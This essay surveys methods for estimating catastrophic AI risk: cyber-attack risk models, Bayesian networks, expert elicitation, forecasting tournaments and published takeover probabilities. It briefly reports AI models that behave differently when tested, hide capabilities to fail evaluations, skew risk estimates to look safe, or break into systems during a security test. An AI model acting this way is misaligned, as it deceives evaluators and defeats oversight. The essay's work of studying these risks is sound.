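The chance of success depends on three stages, with probabilities of 50%, 40% and 25% without AI and 60%, 50% and 30% with it. AI raises none of these probabilities by more than a quarter, yet the best guess for total damage rises more than sixfold.

The range in the bottom row is too wide to be useful because independent errors partly cancel, as in the soot estimates for nuclear winter. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the uncertainty about each factor follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and the errors are independent. The annual damage then has a 90% chance of being between about $70 million and $1.5 billion. Its mean is about $500 million, well above the $324 million from multiplying the best guesses, because a few very bad possibilities raise the average. The chance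 that damage exceeds $1 billion is about 11%.

The assumption that the errors are independent is doubtful, because an AI system that is unexpectedly good at one part of a crime will probably be good at the others. If all four errors were perfectly correlated, the chance of exceeding $1 billion would rise to 26% and the mean to $1.5 billion, with every best guess unchanged. The SaferAI team accounts for some of this correlation by asking about each stage assuming the previous one succeeded. It leaves out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although an easier crime should attract more criminals.

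The team can also use the ranges to see where more research would help. The 90% range extends a factor of 4.6 above and below $324 million. Learning the exact damage per success would reduce that factor to 2.9, but learning the exact chance of success would reduce it only to 4.4. Better hacking benchmarks would therefore narrow the range only slightly, because they mostly help estimate the chance of success.

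### From a test score to a real attack

In step 5, the experts look at a benchmark task and estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to an AI system would be to complete this stage if that task were the hardest the system could do. They assume that the system succeeds at the task more than nine times out of ten and usually fails at anything harder. The team repeats the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty and can then draw a curve through the answers. When a company releases a new AI system, anyone can find its benchmark score on the curve and read off a probability of success.

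The curve that converts a benchmark score into a probability is the weakest part of the method. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that no objectively verifiable data connect a benchmark score with a change in any of their factors, so the probability comes from somebody's judgement, however precisely a company measures the score. If the curve is wrong, the estimate for every future AI system will be wrong too.

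The experts also had to extrapolate far beyond what the benchmarks measure. Neither benchmark tests whether an AI system can deceive people, so the estimates for phishing are based on tasks involving puzzles and software flaws. Cybench ranks its tasks by how long the fastest human team took, but a tedious task can take a long time without being difficult. BountyBench has no reliable ranking, so the researchers combined four rankings produced by a language model and had a specialist check some of them. AI systems don't always solve tasks in the order of either benchmark's ranking. One of the human experts gave the same estimate for every task, regardless of difficulty.

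Jackson and colleagues consider benchmarks most useful for showing that an ability exists. They are poor measures of how likely anyone is to use it or how much damage would follow. Companies can also tune their systems to do well on a benchmark, and a system may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

An experiment can replace expert judgement for a single input to a risk model. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues reported a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory tasks. Some could use language models, while the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

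These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2 to 2.8 for the success rate with language models divided by the rate without them. The language models may have done anything from cutting the novices' chances by four-fifths to nearly tripling them. The trial is good evidence against a tenfold gain, but it would have needed around 320 people in each group to detect a doubling reliably.

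The result can still narrow a risk model. Murray and colleagues describe Luca Righetti's estimate of how much the risk of a deliberate epidemic would grow if AI enabled an extra ten in every hundred science and engineering students to make a dangerous virus. In the trial, the 95% interval for the difference between groups runs from about 9 percentage points in favour of the internet to 6 in favour of the language models. A gain of ten points therefore looks unlikely, to the extent that Hong's novices and tasks resemble Righetti's students and viruses.

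However, the language models in the trial dated from mid-2025, and companies have released much more capable ones since. The trial also measured only the chance of success, not the number of people who try. If AI persuaded ten times as many people to try, the expected damage could rise tenfold even if it didn't improve anyone's laboratory work. Nobody can run a trial to estimate the inputs that depend on spy agencies, because the agencies will not take part.

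### Two other designs

The SaferAI team estimates the risk from a particular attack as a sum of money. An earlier proposal by Jackson, summarised by Jackson and colleagues, estimates how likely it is that an AI-assisted threat has crossed a limit that a government might set. It uses a Bayesian network, which is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a table of conditional probabilities for each variable. SaferAI also uses a simple Bayesian network, but mainly to multiply its estimates. Jackson's version includes defences as variables and is designed to combine different kinds of evidence.

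Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that an AI system can do something dangerous. They have a test that a capable system passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 10% of the time. A pass raises the probability that the system is capable to 69%, and a failure lowers it to 2.7%. Now suppose that a capable system might hide its ability, so that it would pass only half the time. A failure then lowers the probability only to 12%.

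If analysts use the same test in twenty risk models and it misses something an AI system can do, that common-cause failure will make all twenty estimates too low. Murray and colleagues expect the chance of such a miss to be the largest source of uncertainty once modellers include it.

Bayesian networks become unwieldy as they grow. A variable with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table of 1,024 probabilities, and there will be data for hardly any of them. A standard network also can't contain loops, which makes it hard to represent attackers who adapt to a defence and defenders who adapt in turn.

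Wisakanto and colleagues have adapted the engineers' method of probabilistic risk assessment, which includes fault and event trees, to AI. They don't begin with known attacks. As Jackson and colleagues explain, assessors work through a classification of what an AI system can do, what it knows, what it has access to and which parts of society it could affect. They trace paths forward from the system to the harm and backward from the harm to the system, and they consider what happens if it does a task badly as well as if it does it well. The basic formula is another chain:

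P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse | ability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Wisakanto and colleagues put the results in bands that span powers of ten, so an assessor might place a harm between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 without claiming more precision. The bands are too coarse for some purposes, because a safeguard that halves the risk may leave it in the same band and so appear useless. The systematic search also produces many scenarios, and Murray and colleagues worry that assessors will find the choice overwhelming.

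A bank deciding where to spend its security budget would benefit most from SaferAI's approach, which shows which stage of an attack AI helps most. Jackson's network is better suited to a regulator with a limit to enforce, because it can be updated with new evidence and can account for defences. Wisakanto's search is worth doing first, since neither of the other methods can estimate the risk from an attack that nobody has thought of.

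### Putting a price on imagined disasters

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes a way to think of more attacks. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. One team would write detailed stories of disasters. Insurance underwriters, whose job is to price risks, would then estimate how likely each story is and what it would cost. The two groups would repeat this indefinitely, imagining more and more of the catastrophes that nobody had thought of before.

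Terrorism insurance provides a precedent. In 2024 a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive material over Atlanta, and specified the street corner, the time and the wind. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could estimate the losses because they knew which buildings and workers they covered in the area.

Carpenter and colleagues build on a standard insurance equation, in which the total loss over a period is the sum of the losses from each event. If the number of events is independent of their size, the expected annual loss is the expected number of events per year multiplied by the average loss per event. Suppose AI-assisted crimes of a familiar kind happen twice a year and cost $50 million each, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. The writers then describe a disaster that would cost $40 billion, and the underwriters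 give it a 1 in 200 chance each year. This adds $200 million to the expected annual loss, so an estimate based only on past events would miss two-thirds of the $300 million total.

The process can also reduce alarm. A story that sounds frightening in outline may turn out to need several unlikely events when written out in full, and the underwriters would then give it a low probability. This requires underwriters who are independent of the writers, since writers may become attached to their stories. Independence won't remove every bias, though. Underwriters who receive two similar stories may give the pair a higher total probability than they would have given one story, much as Fischhoff's participants were swayed by how a fault tree divided its causes.

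Underwriters usually learn from their mistakes because an insurer that sets its prices too low loses money. The proposal doesn't require anyone to sell insurance against the imagined disasters, and without such policies underwriters would lose that incentive to learn. They would still be good at estimating what a disaster would cost, but it is less clear why they would be good at estimating the chance of an event that has never produced a claim.

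### Coverage and validation

In September 2026 Jackson and colleagues published the questions a workshop of 22 experts had left open. One was how many scenarios a risk model needs. Nobody has an objective test for this, even in cybersecurity, where good lists of attacks exist. Participants thought many current methods give something like a lower bound on the total risk, because they add up only the scenarios somebody chose. A lower bound can help to decide which defence to build first, but it can't show that an AI system is safe to release.

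The cyber models' totals may not even be lower bounds. The SaferAI team counts only the attacks it lists, which makes the total too low. But it also assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders don't improve, which may make each scenario look worse than it is. Because these errors run in opposite directions, the team can't know whether its total is likely to be too high or too low. The Los Alamos physicists avoided this problem by making all their main assumptions err in the same direction.

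In December 2025 Murray and colleagues mentioned that AI agents might become attackers, but they focused on familiar kinds of attack because they expected new ones to be a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. Seven months later, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. A list based on past crimes will leave out events like this, although one incident doesn't prove the team wrong about how much of the total damage new kinds of attack would cause.

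The workshop found validation even harder. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but modellers of AI catastrophe have no such records. They can expose a fragile model through sensitivity analysis, or by checking whether the most important factors stay the same when different experts supply the numbers. A model can pass both checks and still be wrong. The baseline is also disappearing, because once most attackers use AI, nobody will be able to observe attacks made without it.

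Language models used as experts may share the weaknesses of the systems they are assessing. A more capable model might even skew its estimates to make AI look safe. Jackson and colleagues don't rule out the practice, since human experts in both AI and security are scarce, but they call for human supervision and much more testing.

They also suggest building several risk models with different assumptions. Suppose one model puts the annual damage from a type of attack at $200 million and another at $2 billion, but in both, better staff training prevents more damage than new software. A company could reasonably pay for the training without knowing which estimate is more accurate. But if both models take their inputs from the same experts and benchmarks, their agreement is weaker evidence that training prevents more damage.

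Heidy Khlaaf asked people who warn about extinction to make claims that could be publicly proven wrong, and some claims from these models meet that standard. One of SaferAI's risk models predicts a substantial increase in "double extortion" attacks per attacker once AI systems can do every task in BountyBench. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's files and threaten to publish them. Murray and colleagues think security firms should be able to see an increase of that size in their own data. They also want to publish predictions before other researchers run trials like Hong's. A trial would be a cleaner test than the firms' data, because criminals change their methods for many reasons. For example, some ransomware gangs have stopped locking files and now only steal them, so double extortion could become rarer even while AI makes the gangs more dangerous.

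## Eliciting probabilities from experts

The specialists who estimated how much AI would help ransomware gangs could start from records of earlier attacks. There are no such records for human extinction, and no accepted calculation, so any probability has to come from judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. It can stop the loudest person in a meeting from deciding the answer, and some versions test how well the specialists estimate probabilities.

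In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and revise their answers over several rounds. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk each have at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that they answered in three rounds in late 2025. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The risks overlap, so this chance may be much lower, but it can't be below 10%. Another panel of experts put the chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.3%. The two groups probably meant very different things by a catastrophe.

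Anonymous answers protect a shy expert from a domineering one, but they don't reveal which of the two is better at judging probabilities.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician then at Delft University of Technology, published a method for testing this in 1991, called the classical model. Experts answer the questions the study is about, along with some seed questions, whose answers the analysts know and the experts don't. In a study of food poisoning, a seed question might be how many salmonella cases a certain country recorded last year. Analysts have used the method in aviation, nuclear safety and climate science, among other fields, according to *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*.

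For each question, an expert usually gives three numbers. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true value is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These numbers divide the possible values into four bins. If she is well calibrated, about 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true values will fall into the first, second, third and fourth bins.

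Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and call the shares she actually gets on N seed questions s₁ to s₄. The analysts measure the gap between the two:

D = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

They then turn D into a calibration score:

C = P(χ² ≥ 2 × N × D)

Here χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. C is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The best possible score is 1.

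An expert could earn a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless, so the analysts also calculate an information score. For each question they choose a background range wide enough to hold all the experts' answers, and work out the fraction of it, r, that lies in each of her bins. Then:

information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Her information score is the average of this over the questions, and it rises as her ranges get narrower. Her weight is proportional to C times her information score, and analysts may drop anyone whose C falls below a cutoff. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

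Suppose Ana and Ben each answer 20 seed questions, and the ranges in the table are typical of their answers on a background range from 0 to 100:

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four bins | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Typical three numbers | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.007 |
| Share of the weight | 96% | 4% |

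Ben's ranges should have contained the true value 18 times out of 20, but they did so only 12 times. His answers are five times as informative as Ana's, but he gets hardly any weight because calibration scores can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, while information scores rarely differ by much. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, which assesses a World Health Organization study of foodborne disease, describes even a twofold difference in information as very noticeable.

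### Whether the weights help

In early tests, Cooke and a colleague found that his weights did better than a simple average of the experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that they graded the results on the same seed questions, and with the same product of scores, that they had used to set the weights. This overlap should favor his weights over the simple average.

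Later researchers split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments”*, written by people who use Cooke's method, reports that Eggstaff and colleagues did this for every possible split in 62 studies. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reported on 33 newer studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of these studies on the questions used to set the weights, and in 26 on the questions held back for testing. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win in 26 or more of the 33 studies about one time in a thousand.

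Performance weighting's 26 wins came from narrower ranges. On questions that weren't used to set the weights, the performance-weighted forecasts were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones, but their calibration score was only about three-quarters as high. Multiplying the two ratios gives a combined score about 50% higher. Someone who mainly wants to avoid outcomes outside the forecast range might reasonably prefer equal weighting.

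*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) lists two older criticisms of the method. The weights depend on the choice of seed questions, and the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert can sometimes improve her score by giving ranges she doesn't believe. The paper adds that a single surprise can cause errors on several seed questions at once. Suppose all 20 questions are about flu in a single year, and an exceptionally mild winter puts six true answers below Ana's lowest numbers. If her four bins then contain 6, 6, 7 and 1 answers, her calibration score drops from 0.83 to 0.004, although her only mistake was failing to foresee a winter that nobody could have predicted.

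To apply the method to human extinction, researchers would have to find seed questions closely related to extinction, and questions about next year's AI systems may not be close enough.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock helped found, tried to get better estimates by having forecasters debate each other. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other risks. Participants first made forecasts alone, then worked in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally read what another team had written.

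The organisers offered money for accurate forecasts on questions that would soon be settled, and for explanations that persuaded others. For questions about 2100 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. If everyone is looking for the truth, the best way to predict their answers should be to look for it too. Reciprocal scoring has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some trials, such as forecasts of the effects of COVID policies.

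In a forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, consider the tournament the best exercise of its kind, but point out that estimates varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter gave 0.25% or less. Among the superforecasters, a quarter gave at least 1% and another quarter gave practically zero.

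The two groups had months to persuade each other and a financial incentive to succeed, yet the organisers reported that "few minds were changed". In a follow-up study, 22 people who disagreed about AI looked for the questions that divided them. At the end, the worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When the organisers asked instead about the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years, the estimates were 32% and 1%. The sceptics' estimate was about eight times higher for this event, but the two groups were still far apart.

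The forecasters probably disagreed mainly because they began with different general views of how the world works, as the follow-up study also suggests. One person may think that societies usually notice a danger and fix it, while another thinks that a more capable species usually wins, and an argument about AI gives them little evidence about either view. If they had disagreed mainly because some knew facts that others didn't, a few months of discussion should have brought their estimates closer.

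Reciprocal scoring can also discourage forecasters from reporting their own beliefs. A forecaster who privately believes 5% but expects most others to answer 0.4% will score higher by predicting 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that anyone who enters a similar contest can easily copy the tournament's published medians.

### Estimates from 2026

The institute now also runs a standing panel of specialists, which Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) introduced in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. In May and June 2026 the panel estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put it at 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

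The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the experts also gave estimates for two imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median estimate for 2050 was 1% in the slow world and 5% in the rapid one. For 2030 the gap was proportionally much wider, at 0.08% and 1%. Experts who agreed about the danger of very capable AI could therefore give different overall estimates if they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

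The panel thought a smaller disaster was far more likely. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2050. Any catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would also meet that threshold, so the medians suggest about a 3% chance of the larger disaster if the threshold is met.

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models for forecasts as well. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces the Automated AI Risk Outlook, which reports the median forecast of four leading models. On 10 September the median was a 0.47% chance that AI would be the proximate cause of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2030, and a 6% chance by 2050. Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra).

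The institute trusts these forecasts because an AI model matched superforecasters on the institute's forecasting benchmark in July 2026. But a benchmark can only be used to score forecasts on questions that already have answers. The four models also come from two companies and probably learned from much of the same text, including human estimates of this risk, so their agreement is weaker evidence.

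Paul Christiano, who co-invented a technique used to train ChatGPT, has publicly estimated the risks of AI for years. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10% to 20%, according to Fortune's *AI has a '10 or 20% chance' of conquering humanity* (2023). That spring he wrote that there was a 46% chance humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI. The second figure is much higher because it includes the many ways to mess up the future without killing most people.

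Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit in September 2026. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he warns of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI and puts the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. These figures imply a risk of about 11% over the second and third years if people keep control through the first. He says his estimates are subjective beliefs and that he doesn't claim to have a model behind them.

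In a series of lectures two months later, he said more starkly that developing AI in the fastest and easiest way would make a takeover "something like a coin flip" (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*).

| Event | Who gave the estimate | When | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction caused by AI | AI experts in the tournament | 2022 | 3% by 2100 |
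| Human extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters in the tournament | 2022 | 0.38% by 2100 |
| AI directly causes the death of over a tenth of humanity within five years | Expert panel | May–June 2026 | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050, 5% by 2100 |
| AI is the proximate cause of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity | Four AI models | September 2026 | 0.01% within a year, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050, 12.3% by 2100 |
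| Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI | Christiano | September 2026 | 4% within a year, 15% within three |
| AI takeover if developers go as fast as they can | Christiano | November 2026 | About 50%, no exact deadline |

Christiano's estimate for the next year is 400 times that of the AI models. Some of the difference arises because the estimates cover different events, since people could lose control of AI and survive. But Christiano thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die in a takeover. Even if only one loss of control in ten killed a tenth of humanity, his figure would imply a risk of 0.4%, which is still 40 times the models' estimate. Evan Hubinger puts the chance that everyone dies within a decade at more than 10%, which is also far above the panel's figures, even though he is estimating a much worse event.

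Estimates also change meaning as people repeat them. In its September announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote that Dario Amodei had estimated a 25% chance of human extinction, but he had told Axios a year earlier that things might go "really, really badly". In a November interview quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano described the danger over the next year as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He may not have changed his mind, even though this sounds higher than his 4%, because 4% is proportionally closer to 10% (a factor of 2.5) than to 1% (a factor of four). Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* reported another figure from him, a chance of perhaps 20% that misaligned AI will stop people from living normally within a year. That figure included collateral damage, but the headline mentioned only death and slavery.

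### Numbers without a reference class or a theory

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that governments should not base policy on any of these numbers. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

An expert can estimate a probability from past frequencies, as a car insurer does. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these cases bears on the main unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

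An expert can also deduce the probability from a theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids, partly relying on past frequencies. They have observed thousands of small impacts, they know how the frequency of impacts falls as size increases, and they can calculate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. So they can estimate the frequency of an impact that nobody has ever seen. Nobody knows of a similar relationship between small AI accidents and large ones.

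Without an explicit model, a forecaster has to ask people to trust her judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the explanations that participants in a 2022 forecasting tournament had written and found speculation anyone could offer, such as an AI that accidentally kills everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster. They also doubt that a good record of forecasting elections is much evidence of skill at forecasting extinction, or that averaging many forecasts helps when the forecasters may share the same bias. They expect the estimates to be too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

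The suspected bias is a reason to discount the high estimates somewhat, but not to conclude that the risk is small, since by their own argument nobody has a sound basis for saying how large it is.

Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replied that people who refuse to give probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Kapoor had called the risk "not urgent or serious", and readers will disagree about what probability that means. Hickman also argued that a forecast doesn't need a clear reference class. On 15 December 2021, when one magazine wrote that Moscow probably wouldn't attack Ukraine, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of an invasion by the end of 2022 at 34%. They raised it to 45% in late January and to 70% on 11 February, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

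The invasion is a good example of how to forecast an unusual event, but it is a weak answer to Narayanan and Kapoor. The forecasters had satellite pictures of Russian troops and centuries of other wars to learn from, and they found out within three months whether they were right. Forecasters of human extinction have no comparable evidence or feedback.

Hickman's better argument is that probabilities make people's reasoning easier to check. She imagined a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and would raise it to one in a thousand if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. The sceptic gives such an attack a 1% chance. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one in a thousand risk afterwards is one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman seems not to have noticed, but her mistake supports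 her point, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had called the risk "negligible" now and "small" after an attack.

Christiano agrees with much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the evidence. He said in a lecture that he knows of no quantitative model or reference class that could show whether the risk of a takeover is 10% or 50%. He still thinks the danger is urgent, while they think the numbers should be kept out of policy. But officials have to decide how much to spend on preventing a takeover even if they ignore the numbers. They should treat each estimate as a report of what somebody believes and ask for the reasons.

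Narayanan and Kapoor have no objection to forecasting as research, and Narayanan is one of the authors of the expert panel's first paper.

### Whether explaining a mechanism changes minds

People who ask an expert for the reasons behind a probability may hope that trying to explain them will make an overconfident expert more moderate. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how the devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain.

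In 2013, Philip Fernbach and three colleagues asked Americans for their positions on policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system for carbon emissions, then had them explain how each policy would produce its effects. After explaining, the participants claimed to understand the policies less well, and their positions became more moderate. Listing reasons for a position did not have this effect. In another experiment, people who had explained a policy were less likely to donate a small bonus to a group campaigning on it than people who had listed reasons for their position.

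Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio repeated two of these experiments in three studies published in 2021, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. Explaining a policy again lowered people's confidence that they understood it, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. In 2022 Steven Sloman, one of Fernbach's original colleagues, and Marc-Lluís Vives suggested that the effect depends on the kind of issue. They found that explaining a policy moderated people's positions on policies they judge by their consequences, but not on those that touch on sacred values.

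So asking people to explain a mechanism can show them how little they know, but it may well not change their opinions. These experiments tested members of the public on ordinary policies, and experts on AI may respond differently. The 2022 tournament is closer to the case of AI, and its participants wrote and read many explanations without changing their minds much.

Describing a mechanism can also make an event seem more likely. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The second group's estimates were more than three times as high, although an invasion and a suspension together can't be more likely than a suspension for any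 reason. The invasion gave the forecasters a cause for the suspension, which made it easier to imagine.

A critic who demands a detailed story of how AI kills everyone may end up more frightened than the story justifies. He can guard against this by writing down his own estimate of the risk before he hears the story, and by asking afterward how likely each step is.

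## Checking forecasters against nearer events

If an engineer warns that a bridge will collapse within fifty years, nobody will know for decades whether she is right. But if she expects the collapse because salt is corroding the steel, she should also expect cracks within five years, and anyone can look for them. If no cracks have appeared by then, her warning loses much of its support, though the bridge may still fall for another reason.

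People can test warnings about AI in the same way, by asking what a forecaster's model implies for the next few years and comparing that with what happens. The results may show how good the forecaster is. They can also count for or against the warning itself, if the forecaster said beforehand how much each possible event would change her estimate.

### What Tetlock found

Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from 284 people who advised or commented on politics and economics for a living. Tim Harford, an economist who wrote about P(doom) in the Financial Times in September 2026, recalls that Tetlock realised early on how vague experts are and how rarely anyone holds them to account. A warning that a country "may soon" face a currency crisis, for example, sets no deadline and doesn't define a crisis. Tetlock asked for probabilities of well-defined events by fixed dates,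 then waited to see what happened. When he published the results in 2005, the average expert had done little better than somebody who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules such as assuming that a trend will continue.

Between 2011 and 2015 Tetlock ran teams in a forecasting tournament for the American intelligence agencies and identified unusually accurate forecasters, whom he called superforecasters. Most of their questions had answers within about a year. In his earlier study, experts' accuracy fell towards chance when they forecast about five years ahead. Accuracy falls more slowly on some subjects. Tetlock and colleagues later scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, even 25 years ahead, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

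Harford notes that "set a deadline and wait" is not a wholly satisfactory way to test a prediction that all humans will die. *Improving judgments of existential risk*, which proposes a new generation of forecasting tournaments, attributes stalled long-term debates to the lack of a reliable way to weigh conflicting claims. It recommends holding forecasters accountable for their short-term accuracy while experimenting with other methods for the long term.

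### How the forecasts of 2022 turned out

The superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament, who disagreed so widely about extinction, also answered questions about the next few years. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that the two groups had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

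| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters did so by more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying each group's probabilities would make the outcomes about 65 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But much faster improvement in language models than expected could explain all four. Comparing the groups' average probabilities gives a factor of only 2.5. The strength of the evidence that the experts understood AI progress better is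 somewhere between those two factors.

Forecasters in the same tournament made the opposite error about green technology, expecting more progress than occurred. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 320,000 and the median expert 600,000. So the superforecasters didn't underestimate progress in every technology, and the experts, who were closer on AI, were further off on these questions.

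The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Tetlock found much the same in 2005. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

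The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so neither people who are worried about these risks nor people who aren't can cite the better forecasters as support. This is weak evidence that no connection exists, because a score on 38 questions is partly luck, which would make a real connection between skill and beliefs about extinction harder to detect.

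More of the questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Forecasts of AI benchmarks since then

The experts' record didn't improve much when the institute asked a new panel about a harder test. *LiveCodeBench Pro* introduced a benchmark of programming-contest problems and reported that the best model, without external tools, solved none of the hard ones. In late 2025 the institute asked its panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had already scored 33% by the time the institute published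 these forecasts.

GPT-5.2 got that score on the problems from the third quarter of 2025. The benchmark's makers keep adding new problems, so a model may do worse on a later set, but the institute says its question will resolve at 33% or more regardless. A reader commented under the post that the set had only 15 hard problems and that GPT-5.2 solved five. If so, a model able to solve 14% of such problems would get five or more right about 5% of the time by luck, and such a lucky score becomes more likely when several models take the test. The median forecast was too low for the question the panel answered, but it is less certain how far the experts misjudged the ability behind the score.

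Other forecasters have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals, who answered a survey inspired by an outlook much like that of *AI 2027*. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that this would turn out extremely badly. Their median forecasts for the end of 2025 were almost exactly right on a benchmark of machine-learning research and on one of very hard mathematics. They were 7 points too high on a software benchmark, 13 too low on one for using ordinary computer programs, and 20 too low on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles that SaferAI used.

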